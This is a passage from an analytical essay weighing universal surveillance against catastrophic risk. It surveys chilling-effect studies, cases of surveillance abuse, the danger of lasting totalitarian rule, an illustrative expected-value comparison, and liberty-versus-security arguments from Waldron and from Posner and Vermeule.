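In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in June 2013, views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Comparison articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop. Part of the fall may reflect fading interest in the Boston Marathon bombing, which had happened two months before the disclosures.

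*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, used Google Trends to track 282 search terms that people had rated by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the American government. Searches for the riskiest terms fell by a few percent. A later version of the study covered 41 countries. Google Trends reports only relative popularity, so the data can't show whether people stopped looking or moved to another search engine.

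Experiments can isolate the effect better, though in artificial conditions. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of 255 participants that the government might be monitoring them, then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. Among people who considered surveillance justified, the reminder made those who thought they held a minority opinion less willing to speak. This matters because a society needs to hear unpopular opinions, and supporters of surveillance may not notice that surveillance is affecting them.

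The evidence about AI chats is thinner. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users for *It's a Fair Game* (2024) and found that some left out or falsified sensitive details in their chats. The interviews don't show how many people would stop asking about an illness or a violent thought if they expected the company to call the police.

Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) studied the effects of much heavier surveillance by comparing neighbouring counties in the former East Germany. The Stasi, its secret police, had recruited more informers in some districts than in others. Where informers had been more common, people still trusted each other less after reunification and the local economy performed worse. The Stasi also punished people, so these results reflect repression as well as surveillance. A panopticon that only ever stopped mass murderers would do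 less damage, but it would watch people far more closely than the Stasi could.

### When monitoring changes its purpose

Officials who run a surveillance system for one purpose may later use it for others. Singapore's government promised in 2020 to use its TraceTogether system only for Covid-19 contact tracing. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public anger, Parliament limited police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes, such as murder and terrorism.

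China offers an example of political abuse, in which officials used a tool for controlling an infectious disease as a way to stop a demonstration about banks. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings planned to protest in the city of Zhengzhou. Many found that their pandemic health codes had turned red, which barred them from travelling. A local investigation found that officials had turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, and five officials were punished.

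Democracies have abused surveillance too. In the 1960s the FBI tapped Martin Luther King's telephones on the grounds that communists might be influencing him, and then used recordings of his private life to try to discredit him. In 1964 it sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

These cases show what can happen but not how often. Nielsen is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. The agency's inspector general counted only 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse by its staff between 2003 and 2013, though that count excludes undetected misuse. Nielsen asks whether designers could create "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and protect liberties. He is right that few surveillance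 systems have had independent overseers or a design that put the public first. But a mathematical proof about software can't stop a later government from replacing the software.

### Totalitarian rule as a catastrophe in its own right

The worst outcome of surveillance would be a tyranny that nobody could remove. Bostrom himself counts this among existential risks, and in an interview with UnHerd he gave the example of a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia that you could never overthrow".

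In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000 (passage reproduced in Econlib, 2008). Spread evenly, that is about half a percentage point per century. He described the figure as guesswork, so it is useful mainly as evidence that someone who had studied the subject did not treat the risk as negligible.

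Caplan also explained that totalitarian governments have tended not to last because succession is their weak point (Econlib, 2005). When a dictator dies, the next leader may no longer believe in the system. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn undermines their faith in the system. Caplan therefore feared any technology that solved the problem of succession and any movement towards world government.

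Bostrom's remedy would help a tyrant with both problems. Universal surveillance could expose a disloyal heir years before he took power, and strong global governance could remove the freer countries. AI might also reduce a ruler's dependence on soldiers and police, who have always been able to refuse orders. Bostrom mentions in a note that a centralised AI police force might reliably suppress resistance. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also warns that a small group with loyal AI systems might seize power with little human help. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points to further work on malevolent leaders.

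Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp call this kind of danger "response risk" in *Democratising Risk*. They warn that people who study existential risks could recommend responses that do more harm than good, and they want decisions about such risks to be more democratic. Hobson and Corry add in *Existential security* (2023) that a powerful group could pursue its own interests while claiming to protect humanity.

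Hobson and Corry accuse Bostrom of embracing security thinking uncritically. Ćirković says they misunderstand Bostrom, who ties the severity of his measures to the size of the threat. Ćirković seems right, but the worry about who would be in charge remains. Bostrom writes that, for his hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower became dominant and could impose a scheme on everyone else.

### Comparing the losses

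Universal surveillance has a positive expected value over some period if

$$\Delta p_C\,L_C > \Delta p_T\,L_T + K$$

Here $\Delta p_C$ is the fall in the probability of a technological catastrophe and $L_C$ is the loss it would cause. $\Delta p_T$ is the rise in the probability of lasting totalitarian rule and $L_T$ is the loss it would cause. $K$ covers continuing expenses and harms, such as equipment, silenced opinions, wrongful arrests and lesser abuses. Bostrom thinks savings from reduced crime might exceed the running costs, which would lower $K$ and could make it negative.

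These losses can be compared using a common unit, the value of a year of ordinary life for the whole world. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 50 units, and totalitarian rule makes life half as good for 200 years, a loss of 100 units. If surveillance makes life 2% worse for a century, $K$ is 2 units. The two cases below use these losses with different, invented probabilities for the century.

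| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without surveillance | 20% | 2% |
| Attackers caught | 99.9% | 90% |
| Share of the risk removed | 75% | 25% |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | 15 points | 0.5 points |
| Rise in the chance of totalitarian rule | 2 points | 5 points |
| Expected benefit | 7.5 units | 0.25 units |
| Expected cost | 4 units | 7 units |
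| Verdict | Build it | Don't build it |

Either set of probabilities would be hard to disprove. The favourable verdict reverses if surveillance raises the chance of totalitarian rule by more than 5.5 percentage points instead of 2, or if milder measures, such as DNA screening and better air filters, first halve the chance of catastrophe. In the second case, the expected benefit of surveillance would be 3.75 units, slightly less than its cost. Like a house search, universal surveillance should get credit only for the harm it prevents beyond what milder measures would prevent.

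A believer in the hypothesis might put the loss from extinction far above 50 units, because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. A permanent tyranny could also do great harm to those generations. If both losses are enormous, the comparison depends almost entirely on two small probabilities that nobody can measure.

### Whose liberty, whose security

The inequality adds up everyone's gains and losses. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that this is the right approach. In *Security and Liberty* (2003), written after the September 11 attacks, he questions the popular image of a balance in which people give up liberty to gain security. Usually one group gives up the liberty and another gains the security. Most Americans lost very little when officials detained Muslim immigrants, so it was easy for them to call the exchange reasonable.

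Making everyone wear a tag doesn't fully answer this objection. Everyone would give up the same privacy, but the false alarms wouldn't fall equally. Freedom officers would contact a virologist more often than an accountant, and they might also contact people with unpopular religions or politics more often. Bostrom expects that after several cities had been lost, the public would strongly support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. Those 100 people would lose their freedom to protect everybody else. As with the 13 wrongful arrests for each planner caught in the chatbot example, adding up the losses isn't enough to decide whether a government may do that.

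Waldron also doubts that the exchange would make people safer overall, because a stronger state can itself threaten their security. He adds that people may support a harsh measure because it shows that the government is doing something, even if it prevents no attacks.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend trading some liberty for security in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that once a government has adopted every policy that improves security without reducing liberty, any further gain in security must reduce it. They think judges should generally defer to officials in an emergency, because officials have better information and can act faster. They see little evidence that governments systematically panic, or that powers taken in an emergency always become permanent. They also note that majorities can mistreat minorities in ordinary times as well as in emergencies.

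Their first claim is correct where it applies, but governments often haven't reached that point. The American telephone-records programme reduced privacy without any clear gain in security, so ending it required no sacrifice of security. Their case for deference is also weaker for a permanent global system than for a short emergency, because voters and judges would have no return to normal in which to correct mistakes.

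The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who defend surveillance, argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that people have no moral right to privacy that extra monitoring would violate. Even if they are right, surveillance can cause harms other than loss of privacy, such as wrongful imprisonment because of a camera error.

The expected-loss test is still useful, because a programme that fails it is hard to justify. A programme that passes must also be fair to the people it harms and give them some way to challenge it. Universal surveillance would make such challenges harder than any other kind of monitoring would, because anyone who organised against the system would be under surveillance while doing so.
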